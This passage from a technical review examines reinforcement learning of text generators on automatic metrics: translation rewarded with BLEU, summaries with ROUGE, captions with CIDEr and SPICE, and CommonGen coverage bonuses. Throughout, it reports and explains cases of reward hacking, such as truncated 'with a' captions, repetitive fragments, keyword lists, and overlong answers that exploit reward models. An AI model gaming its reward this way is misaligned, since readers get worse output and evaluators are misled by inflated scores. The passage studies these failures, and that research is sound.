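Comparison with the phrase-based system gives a rough estimate of how much ratings should rise with BLEU. Before reinforcement learning, the neural ensemble scored 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based system, or about 0.18 rating points per point of BLEU. At that rate, the further 0.81 BLEU from reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 rating points. If the difference between the two neural systems' ratings varies by about one point from sentence to sentence, which is a guess, the margin of error over 500 sentences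 is roughly ±0.09. A rise of 0.14 would then probably have shown up, but a rise half that size could easily have gone unnoticed. The estimated rate is also uncertain because it comes from comparing two very different kinds of system. At most, the ratings suggest that BLEU gained through reinforcement learning probably improved translations less for readers than BLEU gained by switching to a neural network.

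This was also a mild test of BLEU as a target, because training began from a strong model, kept a likelihood term and stopped as soon as development BLEU levelled off. The results don't show what longer or stronger optimization would have done to the text. Because of the flat ratings, Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data, citing doubt about whether it improved translations or just the metric.

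### A reward that is always 1

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned the assumption behind all of this, that rewarding GLEU is what raised BLEU.

The argument starts with how REINFORCE behaves without a baseline. BLEU is never negative, so each update makes the sampled translation more probable, whether it is good or bad, and a higher score only makes the increase larger. The model mostly samples words that already have high probability, so those words tend to gain probability even when the reward carries no information. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

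A two-word example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2, and that every sample earns the same reward. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score $z_j$ for each word $j$. If it samples word $i$, REINFORCE changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, r\, \big(\mathbb{1}[j = i] - p_j\big),$$

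where $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ is the reward, $p_j$ is the word's current probability, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for the others. With $r = 1$, sampling "the" raises its score by $0.2\eta$, and sampling "a" lowers the score of "the" by $0.8\eta$. The first happens four times as often, so the average change is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. On average a constant reward teaches the model nothing. But training rarely visits the same source sentence and partial translation more than a handful of times. Over three visits there is a better than even chance that the model samples "the" every time, and then "the" only gains.

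Choshen and colleagues first checked this in a simulation of a single word choice. They took 10,000 next-word distributions from a trained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and applied one REINFORCE step to each, with a constant reward of 1. The average entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The total probability of the ten most likely tokens rose far more often than it fell.

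A second simulation used an informative reward, which gave 2 for the correct token, 1 for any other token that started in the top ten and 0 for the rest. If the correct token started in second place, training moved it to first. If it started third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough to move it to first. If it started lower, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps, which is about as many as Choshen and colleagues think a real training run contains. This matters because when their translation model's first choice differed from the reference, the reference's word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

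They then trained a full German–English system. To reward each word, they sampled 20 completions of the sentence and averaged their BLEU scores. Entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, BLEU rose to 30.72.

A reward with no information about translation quality therefore produced all but 0.01 of the gain. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero, the system failed to learn at all. This is odd if the system was learning from the reward, because centring the reward normally helps REINFORCE, and it did help in their simulations. They concluded that gains in BLEU may come partly from effects unrelated to the reward.

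It is less clear how peakiness would raise BLEU. If training sharpened every distribution without changing how the words ranked, a system that always picks the most likely word would produce the same translations. Beam search could produce different ones, since it compares the total probabilities of whole sentences. Training can also change the ranking of words that were nearly tied. Choshen and colleagues point to earlier work on text generation in which sharpening alone improved scores, but their translation experiment doesn't separate sharpening from other side effects of extra training.

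### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the constant reward had done so well because the model had little left to learn. They tested this by training German–English systems in two set-ups, both with BLEU as the reward. In the in-domain set-up, the model first learned from about 159,000 sentence pairs of TED talks and then did reinforcement learning on the same talks. In the cross-domain set-up, it first learned from 3.9 million pairs of other text, and reinforcement learning had to adapt it to TED talks.

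They also varied the scale of the reward and the amount of exploration, which they thought Choshen and colleagues had neglected. To change the scale, they subtracted a running average from the rewards or rescaled each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so that some rewards became negative. They controlled exploration through the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives more varied samples, and one below 1 gives safer ones.

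They also tried minimum risk training, a relative of REINFORCE that draws several translations of each sentence (five here) and shifts probability among them towards those with higher BLEU. The results below are BLEU scores on TED talks with a beam size of five, and the reinforcement learning results are averages over three runs.

| Training | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first stage | 34.12 | 20.35 |
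| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Plain BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Plain BLEU, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| Plain BLEU, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| BLEU, rescaled | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU minus running average, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In-domain, no method gained more than 0.56 BLEU. Cross-domain, the reward made a large difference. REINFORCE gained up to 4.5 points and minimum risk training up to 6.7, while training with the constant reward gained nothing. Its cross-domain score is the same as the starting model's, presumably because training only made the translations worse and no later version replaced the original. A learning rate ten times lower prevented most of the damage, but the average gain was only 0.09.

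The cross-domain run with a constant reward is also the clearest evidence against peakiness as an explanation, because it produced more peakiness than any other run but left the model more often wrong. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that the average probability of the model's first choice rose by 0.52, which their percentages imply was from about 0.45 to 0.97. The average probability of the reference's word fell by 0.12, whereas it rose by about 0.10 with plain BLEU as the reward.

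The effect of exploration was less consistent. In-domain, raising the temperature to 1.2 roughly halved the growth in the probability of the ten most likely words and lowered BLEU by only 0.09, which suggests that BLEU doesn't depend on peakiness. In the cross-domain runs, though, lower temperatures worked better, and BLEU and peakiness rose together across the three temperatures. Those results alone would leave Choshen and colleagues' explanation plausible, but the constant-reward run rules it out in the cross-domain setting.

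The in-domain comparison doesn't show whether sharpening would have helped, because training with a constant reward barely changed the model. The average probability of the model's first choice grew by only 1%, against 25% with plain BLEU. The constant-reward run neither reproduced nor explained the 0.41-point gain that Choshen and colleagues got from a constant reward.

### Which claims survive

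The choice of reward matters in translation when a model has a lot to learn about a new kind of text. In that setting, a model learned when rewarded with BLEU but not when given a constant reward. Doubts about the reward's effect still apply to models that are already well trained. Choshen and colleagues measured a gain of 0.42 BLEU and reproduced nearly all of it without an informative reward. Gains of this size are common when a model has already learned from the same data, so a paper that reports one needs a control run with an uninformative reward to show that the metric caused the gain.

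The claim that reinforcement learning can't promote unlikely words is only partly true. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that more exploration moved more of the reference's words up from the lowest ranks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai et al., 2022), Choshen's group later traced much of the difficulty to vocabulary size, since a method that learns by trying words has trouble when there are tens of thousands to try. They trained systems to translate four languages into English. Reinforcement learning on BLEU added 0.17 to 0.6 points with the usual large vocabulary, compared with 0.83 to 1.59 points with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. This is good evidence that vocabulary size contributes to the difficulty, but shrinking the vocabulary is not much of a remedy, because in all four languages the small-vocabulary system scored lower after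 reinforcement learning than the large-vocabulary system did before it.

Choshen and colleagues also proved that the common form of minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward. Nothing in the later work contradicts the proof, but the flaw seems to matter little in practice. In their counterexample, the method settles at an expected reward of about 0.560, when the maximum is 0.5625. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, it produced the highest BLEU in both set-ups.

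For Google's system, the peakiness effect is probably not the main explanation. Wu and colleagues subtracted the average of the 15 sampled scores from each score, so if all 15 translations had earned the same reward, the reinforcement learning term would have changed nothing. The smaller benefit from the length and coverage corrections also suggests that the model had learned something specific from GLEU. But they report no control run, and some of the French gain may have come from other aspects of the second stage, such as continuing to train on the references and turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

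These results don't show whether higher BLEU means better translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success in BLEU, which they also used as a stand-in for human feedback. The reference translations needed to compute BLEU can also be used to train the model directly, and in the cross-domain set-up, supervised training on them reached 29.38, higher than any form of reinforcement learning. Yehudai and colleagues had two professional translators compare two systems trained by reinforcement learning. The system they preferred also used word representations from BERT, a language model trained on much more text, and they never compared either system with one trained by likelihood alone.

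*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when BLEU rises by much more than it did at Google. The researchers used GRPO without a KL penalty to train two general-purpose language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to translate between English and Chinese. In one version, the reward was BLEU plus a fixed bonus for the right output format. They scored this version's translations with COMETKiwi and XCOMET, two learned scorers that were not part of its reward.

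| Model and direction | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Chinese–English | 18.23 → 23.56 | 68.27 → 65.35 | 84.99 → 82.12 |
| 7B, English–Chinese | 31.14 → 40.11 | 63.38 → 64.57 | 69.83 → 70.21 |
| 3B, Chinese–English | 14.26 → 21.53 | 64.86 → 66.33 | 76.76 → 81.69 |
| 3B, English–Chinese | 15.90 → 33.70 | 52.05 → 60.58 | 67.13 → 65.67 |

The larger model gained more than five points of BLEU in Chinese–English, while both learned scores fell by about three. In English–Chinese, its BLEU rose by nine points and the learned scores barely moved. The smaller model started from a lower level and mostly improved on the learned scores too, probably because it was still learning to translate. Learned scorers make mistakes, so the fall in Chinese–English is weaker evidence of harm than a fall in human ratings would be. But both scores fell, and one of them, COMETKiwi, doesn't use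 the reference, so it can't be penalizing translations for departing from the reference's wording. Google's raters had found flat quality after a gain of less than one point of BLEU. The larger model's Chinese–English gain was several times larger and probably came with worse translations.

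## Summaries trained on ROUGE and image captions trained on CIDEr

In the translation experiments, researchers needed human raters or learned scorers to tell whether a BLEU reward had harmed the text, and the answer was often unclear. The harm is easier to see in summaries and image captions from models trained on similar scores, because some of the output is plainly broken. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2018 and used small recurrent networks, but they are still useful because readers can often trace a fault in the text to the part of the scoring formula that rewarded it.

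### News summaries trained on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The training set had about 287,000 articles, with reference summaries averaging 53 tokens. After a warm start they switched to self-critical training, a version of REINFORCE that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had devised for captions. The model writes two summaries of each article. It samples one, $y^s$, at random from its own distribution, and writes the other, $\hat{y}$, by taking the most likely word at every step. The score of $\hat{y}$ serves as the baseline:

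$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(y^s, y^*) - r(\hat{y}, y^*)\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

Training therefore favours samples that score higher than what the model would normally write. A constant reward would have no effect, because the two scores would cancel.

The reward was the version of ROUGE-L that combines precision and recall. Paulus and colleagues also trained a mixed model, weighting the reinforcement learning loss at 0.9984 and the likelihood loss at 0.0016. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

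| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst readability. The mixed model kept about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L, and raters found its summaries slightly more readable than the likelihood model's.

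One of the test articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a fault in his car. The reward-only summary starts with a good sentence about this but ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It also wrongly states that Button finished ahead of another driver in a race he didn't start. Its ROUGE-1 is 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. The mixed model's summary is easier to read but wrongly describes Button as someone's teammate. The raters scored readability and relevance but not accuracy, so their ratings don't show whether the mixed model got more facts right.

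The fragments make sense as a way to raise ROUGE-L. If the output has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and the longest sequence they share has $L$, then

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the model adds one more word, which has a probability $p$ of extending the shared sequence. The expected score becomes $2(L+p)/(m+n+1)$, which is higher than before whenever

$$p > \frac{L}{m+n} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

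At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, an extra word raises the expected score if it has more than about a one in five chance of matching. Words such as "in" and "and", or "race" in an article about a race, could easily be that likely to match. The formula doesn't measure whether the words form a sentence, so the model can raise its expected score by adding likely words after it has no more information to add. Standard ROUGE software ignores punctuation, so the stray full stops probably don't lower the score.

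The same rule applies to ROUGE-2, with pairs of words in place of single words. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as a reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly. At a ROUGE-2 of 0.16, a new pair needs only an 8% chance of matching to be worth adding, and the metric doesn't penalize stopping mid-sentence.

### How length confounds ROUGE

A system can therefore raise its ROUGE score by writing more, without getting better at choosing what to include. People also tend to prefer longer summaries, up to a point, because they leave out less. ROUGE and human ratings can rise together because both depend on length, which makes ROUGE look like a better measure of quality than it is.

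In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how closely ROUGE follows the length of a summary. They used Reddit posts whose writers had written their own short summaries, and paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of a post, both from the same model. They then checked how often various automatic rules picked the same summary as the labellers, which guessing would do half the time.

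| Source of the summaries | ROUGE agrees with labeller | ROUGE picks the longer summary | Longer summary is the labeller's choice | Reward model agrees with labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 58.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 60.2% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Model trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 50.3% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
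| Supervised model on news articles, 6.7 billion parameters | 55.2% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 66.5% |

In pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the longer summary slightly more often than to the one people preferred. For news articles, choosing the longer summary predicted the labellers' choices better than ROUGE did. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE predicted the labellers' choices no better than chance. Those pairs were harder to judge, since two labellers agreed on them only 60% of the time, but the reward model, which was trained on labellers' choices to score summaries, still did better than chance.

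Length also affects human evaluations. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones, so some of their advantage could have come from length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much with a regression that predicts the labeller's choice from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal removed about a third of the larger feedback model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Labellers would still have preferred the feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

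### Choosing summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE as a target, though without using it in reinforcement learning. They had the smaller supervised model write $N$ summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. A larger $N$ optimizes the score more strongly, and they tried values up to 2,048. They repeated this with several reward models in place of ROUGE, then asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with the human-written references.

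Summaries selected by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner than those selected by the reward models, and then deteriorated faster. Even at their peak, people preferred them much less often, even though ROUGE scored every candidate against the human-written summary. Unstable training can't be the cause, because every candidate came from an ordinary supervised model and selection involved no further training. For the reward models, selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward. If that also holds for ROUGE, reinforcement learning on ROUGE would have reached a similarly low peak.

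A reward model also fails when a policy is optimized against it strongly enough. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A policy at that stage wrote lines such as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended nearly every summary with "pls", though its summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts. Its KL divergence from its starting model was about 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the final models.

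The formulas for ROUGE and the caption scores usually give at least a plausible explanation of why a phrase scored highly, whereas nobody can tell from inspecting a reward model why "stubbornly postponees" did.

### CIDEr and self-critical captions

Research on image captions in this period relied on COCO, a set of about 123,000 photographs with at least five human captions each. Its usual score was CIDEr, which gives more credit for matching distinctive phrases than common ones. As *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes it, each n-gram gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the caption and falls with the number of images whose captions contain it. Let $g^n(c)$ be the list of weights for the n-grams of length $n$ in caption $c$. The score against reference captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is the average cosine similarity, which measures how far two such lists point in the same direction:

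$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert\, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

The final score averages this over lengths 1 to 4.

The designers expected people to game it. In *CIDEr* (2014) they proposed a sturdier version, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeated n-grams, much as BLEU does. It also multiplies the similarity by a length penalty,

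$$\exp\left(-\frac{(|c| - |s|)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $|c|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference. The default value of $\sigma$ is 6, according to *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022), which makes the penalty mild for small differences. A caption two words too long loses about 5%.

Rennie and colleagues used self-critical training to optimise CIDEr-D and raised the best score on the official COCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. They also trained the same simpler model on each of four scores in turn, including METEOR, a translation score that weights recall more than precision.

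| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 55.4 |

Each model did best on the score it was trained on. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below those from likelihood training alone, whereas training on CIDEr improved all four. This does not establish that CIDEr is a safe reward, because all four scores compare a caption's words with those of the references and so can miss the same flaws. Rennie and colleagues judged the captions by looking at examples and did not report ratings.

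### Captions that stop after "with a"

They describe one such blind spot in an appendix. In early runs, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in CIDEr-D, despite the metric's protections against gaming.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured the problem in a system built on public code for self-critical training. The basic model ended 46% of its captions with phrases like "with a", "on a" or "of a", while the likelihood-trained models never did. A model with attention, which lets it focus on different parts of the image as it writes, ended captions this way 44% of the time on the same images and 73% of the time on the official test server. The caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a" had a CIDEr of 160, compared with the model's average of about 102.

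Ending a caption with "with a" can raise its CIDEr score. Suppose three of the five references for a photograph contain "clock tower with a", followed by "roof" in one, "flag" in another and "balcony" in the third. If the model's caption ends with "clock tower", adding "with a" creates new matches with all three references, including the 4-gram "clock tower with a". Adding "flag" as well would match one reference at most and lower the similarity with the others. The loss can be large because n-grams containing a specific noun are rarer than "with a" and carry more weight. The model can therefore score better by writing the predictable part of the phrase and stopping before the part that depends on what is in the picture.

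The length penalty doesn't prevent this. Two extra words lower the score by about 5% if the caption was already the right length, but raise it by about 6% if the caption was two words short. Clipping doesn't prevent it either, because the references also contain "with a".

Guo and colleagues removed the broken endings and scored the captions again. CIDEr fell from 101.8 to 96.1 for the basic model and from 105.7 to 100.8 for the model with attention. The likelihood-trained versions had scored 89.8 and 95.1, so the endings accounted for nearly half of the CIDEr gain from reinforcement learning. Without the endings, both models scored lower on METEOR than their likelihood-trained versions.

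Rennie and colleagues had already reported that counting the end-of-caption marker as a word completely solved the problem. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains n-grams made of "with", "a" and the end marker, which lower its score because people don't end captions that way. A caption that ends on a noun can earn credit for ending there. The system that Guo and colleagues tested presumably left the marker out.

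Guo and colleagues instead restricted what the model could write during training. It could choose a word only if the resulting run of three or four words occurred at least five times in the human captions, which cut its options from over 9,000 words to 56 on average. This eliminated the broken endings. With four-word runs and attention, the restricted model scored 102.0 on CIDEr. The unrestricted model scored 105.7, but only 100.8 when its broken endings were removed. Volunteers who compared the two models' captions for 200 images preferred the restricted model 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, and called the captions about equal 349 times.

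A later version used a small neural language model to decide which words were allowed. It reached a CIDEr of 105.9 with no broken endings, so the model didn't need them to score as well on those images. On the official test server, however, the version with broken endings still scored higher, 109.3 to 104.3, even though almost three-quarters of its captions were unfinished.

*CIDEr-R* (2021) argues that on datasets whose captions vary a lot in length, the length penalty teaches models to repeat words until their captions reach the length of the reference. The paper proposes a looser length penalty and a separate penalty for repetition.

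### SPICE, and a mixture that worked better

Since CIDEr rewards matching phrases, an obvious alternative was to reward matching content. *SPICE* (2016) introduced a score that parses each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects in the picture with their attributes and relations. "A red bus on a street", for example, gives the objects "bus" and "street", the attribute "bus is red" and the relation "bus on street". If $T(c)$ is the set of such facts in the caption and $T(S)$ the set in all the references combined, the score is

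$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{|T(c) \cap T(S)|}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(c) \cap T(S)|}{|T(S)|},$$

where facts also count as matching if they use synonyms.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) report in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* that SPICE was the only one of the scores that correlated strongly with human ratings, and the only one that ranked human captions above those of the systems entered in the COCO competition. They then used SPICE as a reward, training with a form of REINFORCE that estimates the value of each word by completing the caption several times and averaging the scores.

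The model trained on SPICE wrote repetitive, ungrammatical captions. For a photograph of people playing a video game, its caption ended "in a living room with a man in a chair holding a". The paper prints four of this model's captions, and all four were cut off at the 30-word limit, whereas the model trained on CIDEr ended its captions itself.

This happens because SPICE has no term for grammar or length. It compares sets of facts, so mentioning the same street a third time doesn't lower the score as long as the parser extracts the same facts. The combined references also contain far more facts than a normal caption would, so a model can keep raising recall by adding objects and relations that are probably in the picture. A wrong fact lowers precision, but adding a fact still raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, by the same arithmetic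 as for ROUGE-L.

Based on this, Liu and colleagues argued that a good metric should give good captions high scores and should give high scores only to good captions. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. Tests of correlation with human ratings can miss this failure because they mostly use captions from systems that weren't trained on the metric, and those systems rarely write captions that repeat words like "bus" and "street" for 30 words.

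Their remedy was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. The CIDEr term rewards ordinary phrasing and includes the length penalty. A rambling 30-word caption compared with a 10-word reference keeps only 0.4% of its CIDEr similarity.

Liu and colleagues compared SPIDEr with a reward that mixed BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The mixed reward gave higher scores on every official COCO metric. Three raters judged each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. They rated 38% of the likelihood model's captions okay or better, compared with 87% for a sample of human captions. Both rewards beat likelihood training, and SPIDEr beat the mixed reward by 4 percentage points ($p = 0.014$). All the trained models remained far below the human captions. Liu and colleagues left the SPICE-only model out of the rater study because its output was so poor.

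### ROUGE as a reward for long answers in 2025

A more recent test used chat models, which start out far more fluent than the networks of 2017. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions and follow instructions. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and compared four rewards:

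- ROUGE-L.
- BERTScore, which compares an answer with the reference using a neural network's representations of the words.
- PrefBERT, their own small learned scorer, which compares an answer with the reference and predicts a quality rating. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers.
- GRM, a general reward model that doesn't use the reference.

GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also graded a sample of answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The results for the larger model were:

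| Reward | GPT-4 score | Human score | Words per answer | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.3% |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.2% |

After training on ROUGE-L, the answers were often generic and repetition nearly doubled, but they were nothing like the fragments of 2017. GPT-4 scored them below the starting model's answers, while human graders scored them slightly above, so the evidence of harm is mixed at this model size. The smaller model's GPT-4 score fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62, but no humans graded its answers.

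It isn't clear that the model was gaming ROUGE-L. The score rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest the signal may have been too weak to teach the model much. ROUGE-L could still have rewarded repetition, because a phrase that recurs in the reference can match each time the answer repeats it.

Human raters scored PrefBERT higher than ROUGE-L, but the margin is uncertain. PrefBERT's reported overall score of 3.36 is lower than its scores on all three sets of prompts (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Averaging the three sets equally gives 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L, a lead of 0.35 instead of the reported 0.05. PrefBERT also had a larger share of answers graded 4 or higher, at 51% to 42%.

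The references were part of the problem. Many came from Reddit, and when Li and colleagues trained the same model to imitate them directly, its human score fell to 1.93. ROUGE-L rewards resemblance to these references. PrefBERT also uses them, but because it was trained on human ratings, it may reward good answers that are worded differently.

The GRM reward produced the clearest case of gaming. By step 60 the model was writing answers of the maximum length, and in the final evaluation they averaged 710 words. GPT-4 scored these answers higher than those produced under any other reward, but the human graders scored them well below the starting model's. A held-out evaluator can therefore miss gaming if it shares the reward's bias, which here was toward long answers.

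## Bonuses for covering required content

Some writing tasks require the text to mention certain things, such as the facts in a table or the technical terms in a document. Designers often add a coverage bonus for these tasks. CommonGen, a dataset from 2020, is a simple test case in which the model is given a handful of everyday concepts and has to write one coherent sentence that uses all of them.

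### Repeating and listing

A model might be asked to write a sentence using the concepts "dog, frisbee, throw, catch". A good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The simplest bonus gives one point for every mention of a required word. The good sentence earns 4 points if "throws" and "catches" count as mentions, but writing "dog" ten times earns 10, and the model can keep adding points by repeating the word until it reaches its length limit.

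The obvious repair is to count only the first mention of each word. If $C$ is the set of required words, the reward becomes

$$\text{coverage}(y) = \frac{\text{number of words in } C \text{ that appear in } y}{\text{number of words in } C}.$$

| Output | Points per mention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it | 4 | 4/4 |
| his dog catches the frisbee | 3 | 3/4 |
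| dog dog dog dog dog dog dog dog dog dog | 10 | 1/4 |
| dog frisbee throw catch | 4 | 4/4 |

This prevents repetition but not listing. Coverage is a form of recall, and the formula doesn't penalize bad grammar or nonsense, so the bare list scores the same as the good sentence. Lists even have an advantage during training, because a model that writes real sentences will sometimes leave out a concept. If its sentences cover 3.5 of the four concepts on average, they score 0.875, while lists that include every concept score 1, so reinforcement learning makes lists more likely.

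Adding precision to the reward makes the list score higher than the good sentence. All four words in the list are required, compared with only four of the ten in the sentence, so the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 1 for the list and 0.57 for the sentence. Potential-based shaping doesn't help either, because its bonuses cancel over the whole text and so add nothing to the total reward for covering more required words.

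### CommonGen with and without a warm start

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library for training language models by reinforcement learning, and used CommonGen as one of seven test tasks. The researchers used T5-base, a general-purpose language model with 220 million parameters. They trained it with PPO, a successor to REINFORCE that limits the size of each update, and with their own variant, NLPO, which also restricts the model to its more probable words. All runs had a KL penalty.

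They measured coverage but did not reward it directly. Their reported results come from six separate rewards: ROUGE-1, an average of three ROUGE scores, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE and SPIDEr. But these overlap scores work partly like a coverage bonus on this task, because the reference sentences use the required concepts and a model that writes those words will match them.

In early runs without a warm start, the model learned to repeat the concepts from its prompt, so Ramamurthy and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward if the output shared n-grams with the prompt. Models with a warm start did not have this problem, so they were trained without the penalty. The table gives PPO's test results, as ranges across the six rewards, and average human ratings of coherence.

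| Model | Coverage | BLEU-4 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 91.1% | 0.006 | 2.15 |
| PPO without warm start | 69.3–88.5% | 0.067–0.137 | 2.84 |
| Supervised only | 94.5% | 0.329 | 4.39 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 96.1–97.7% | 0.309–0.342 | 4.14 |

High coverage alone is weak evidence of good output. In the paper's examples, the untuned model mostly copied its prompt, including the instruction to generate a sentence. Copying was enough for 91% coverage, only three points below the supervised model, but the untuned model's BLEU-4 was close to zero.

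Models trained without a warm start gamed their rewards despite the repetition penalty. Given "apron cut hat kitchen sausage", the NLPO model wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". The PPO model wrote "sausage in the kitchen on an apron", which is closer to English but leaves out two concepts. Coverage fell below the untuned model's for all six rewards, presumably because the penalty discouraged copying the whole prompt.

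The problem barely showed in the reward. On the development set, the PPO model trained on ROUGE-1 scored 0.537 on ROUGE-1 with or without a warm start, and the supervised model scored 0.503. ROUGE-1 counts single words in any order, so a jumble scores the same as a sentence made of the same words. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, was 0.093 without the warm start and 0.198 with it.

A warm start gives reinforcement learning good samples to reinforce, because the model already writes sentences when training begins. It also changes the effect of the KL penalty, which favours copying if the starting model copies its prompt. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that on tasks where the untuned model does badly, the penalty can push the policy towards nonsense, and that it needs to be measured against a supervised model.

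### Did the warm-started models improve?

All six PPO rewards raised coverage after a warm start. METEOR raised it the most, from 94.5% to 97.7%, which fits METEOR's greater weight on recall. But BLEU-4 rose with four of the rewards and fell with two, and SPICE fell with all six, even when SPICE was the reward. Training on CIDEr lowered the test CIDEr from 16.4 to 15.5.

Human raters slightly preferred the sentences from before reinforcement learning. Three people rated each of 100 sentences per model. Average coherence fell from 4.39 to 4.14 after PPO, and common sense fell from 4.21 to 4.03. Both differences are on the edge of statistical significance, and the raters agreed with each other only weakly. The drops after NLPO were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

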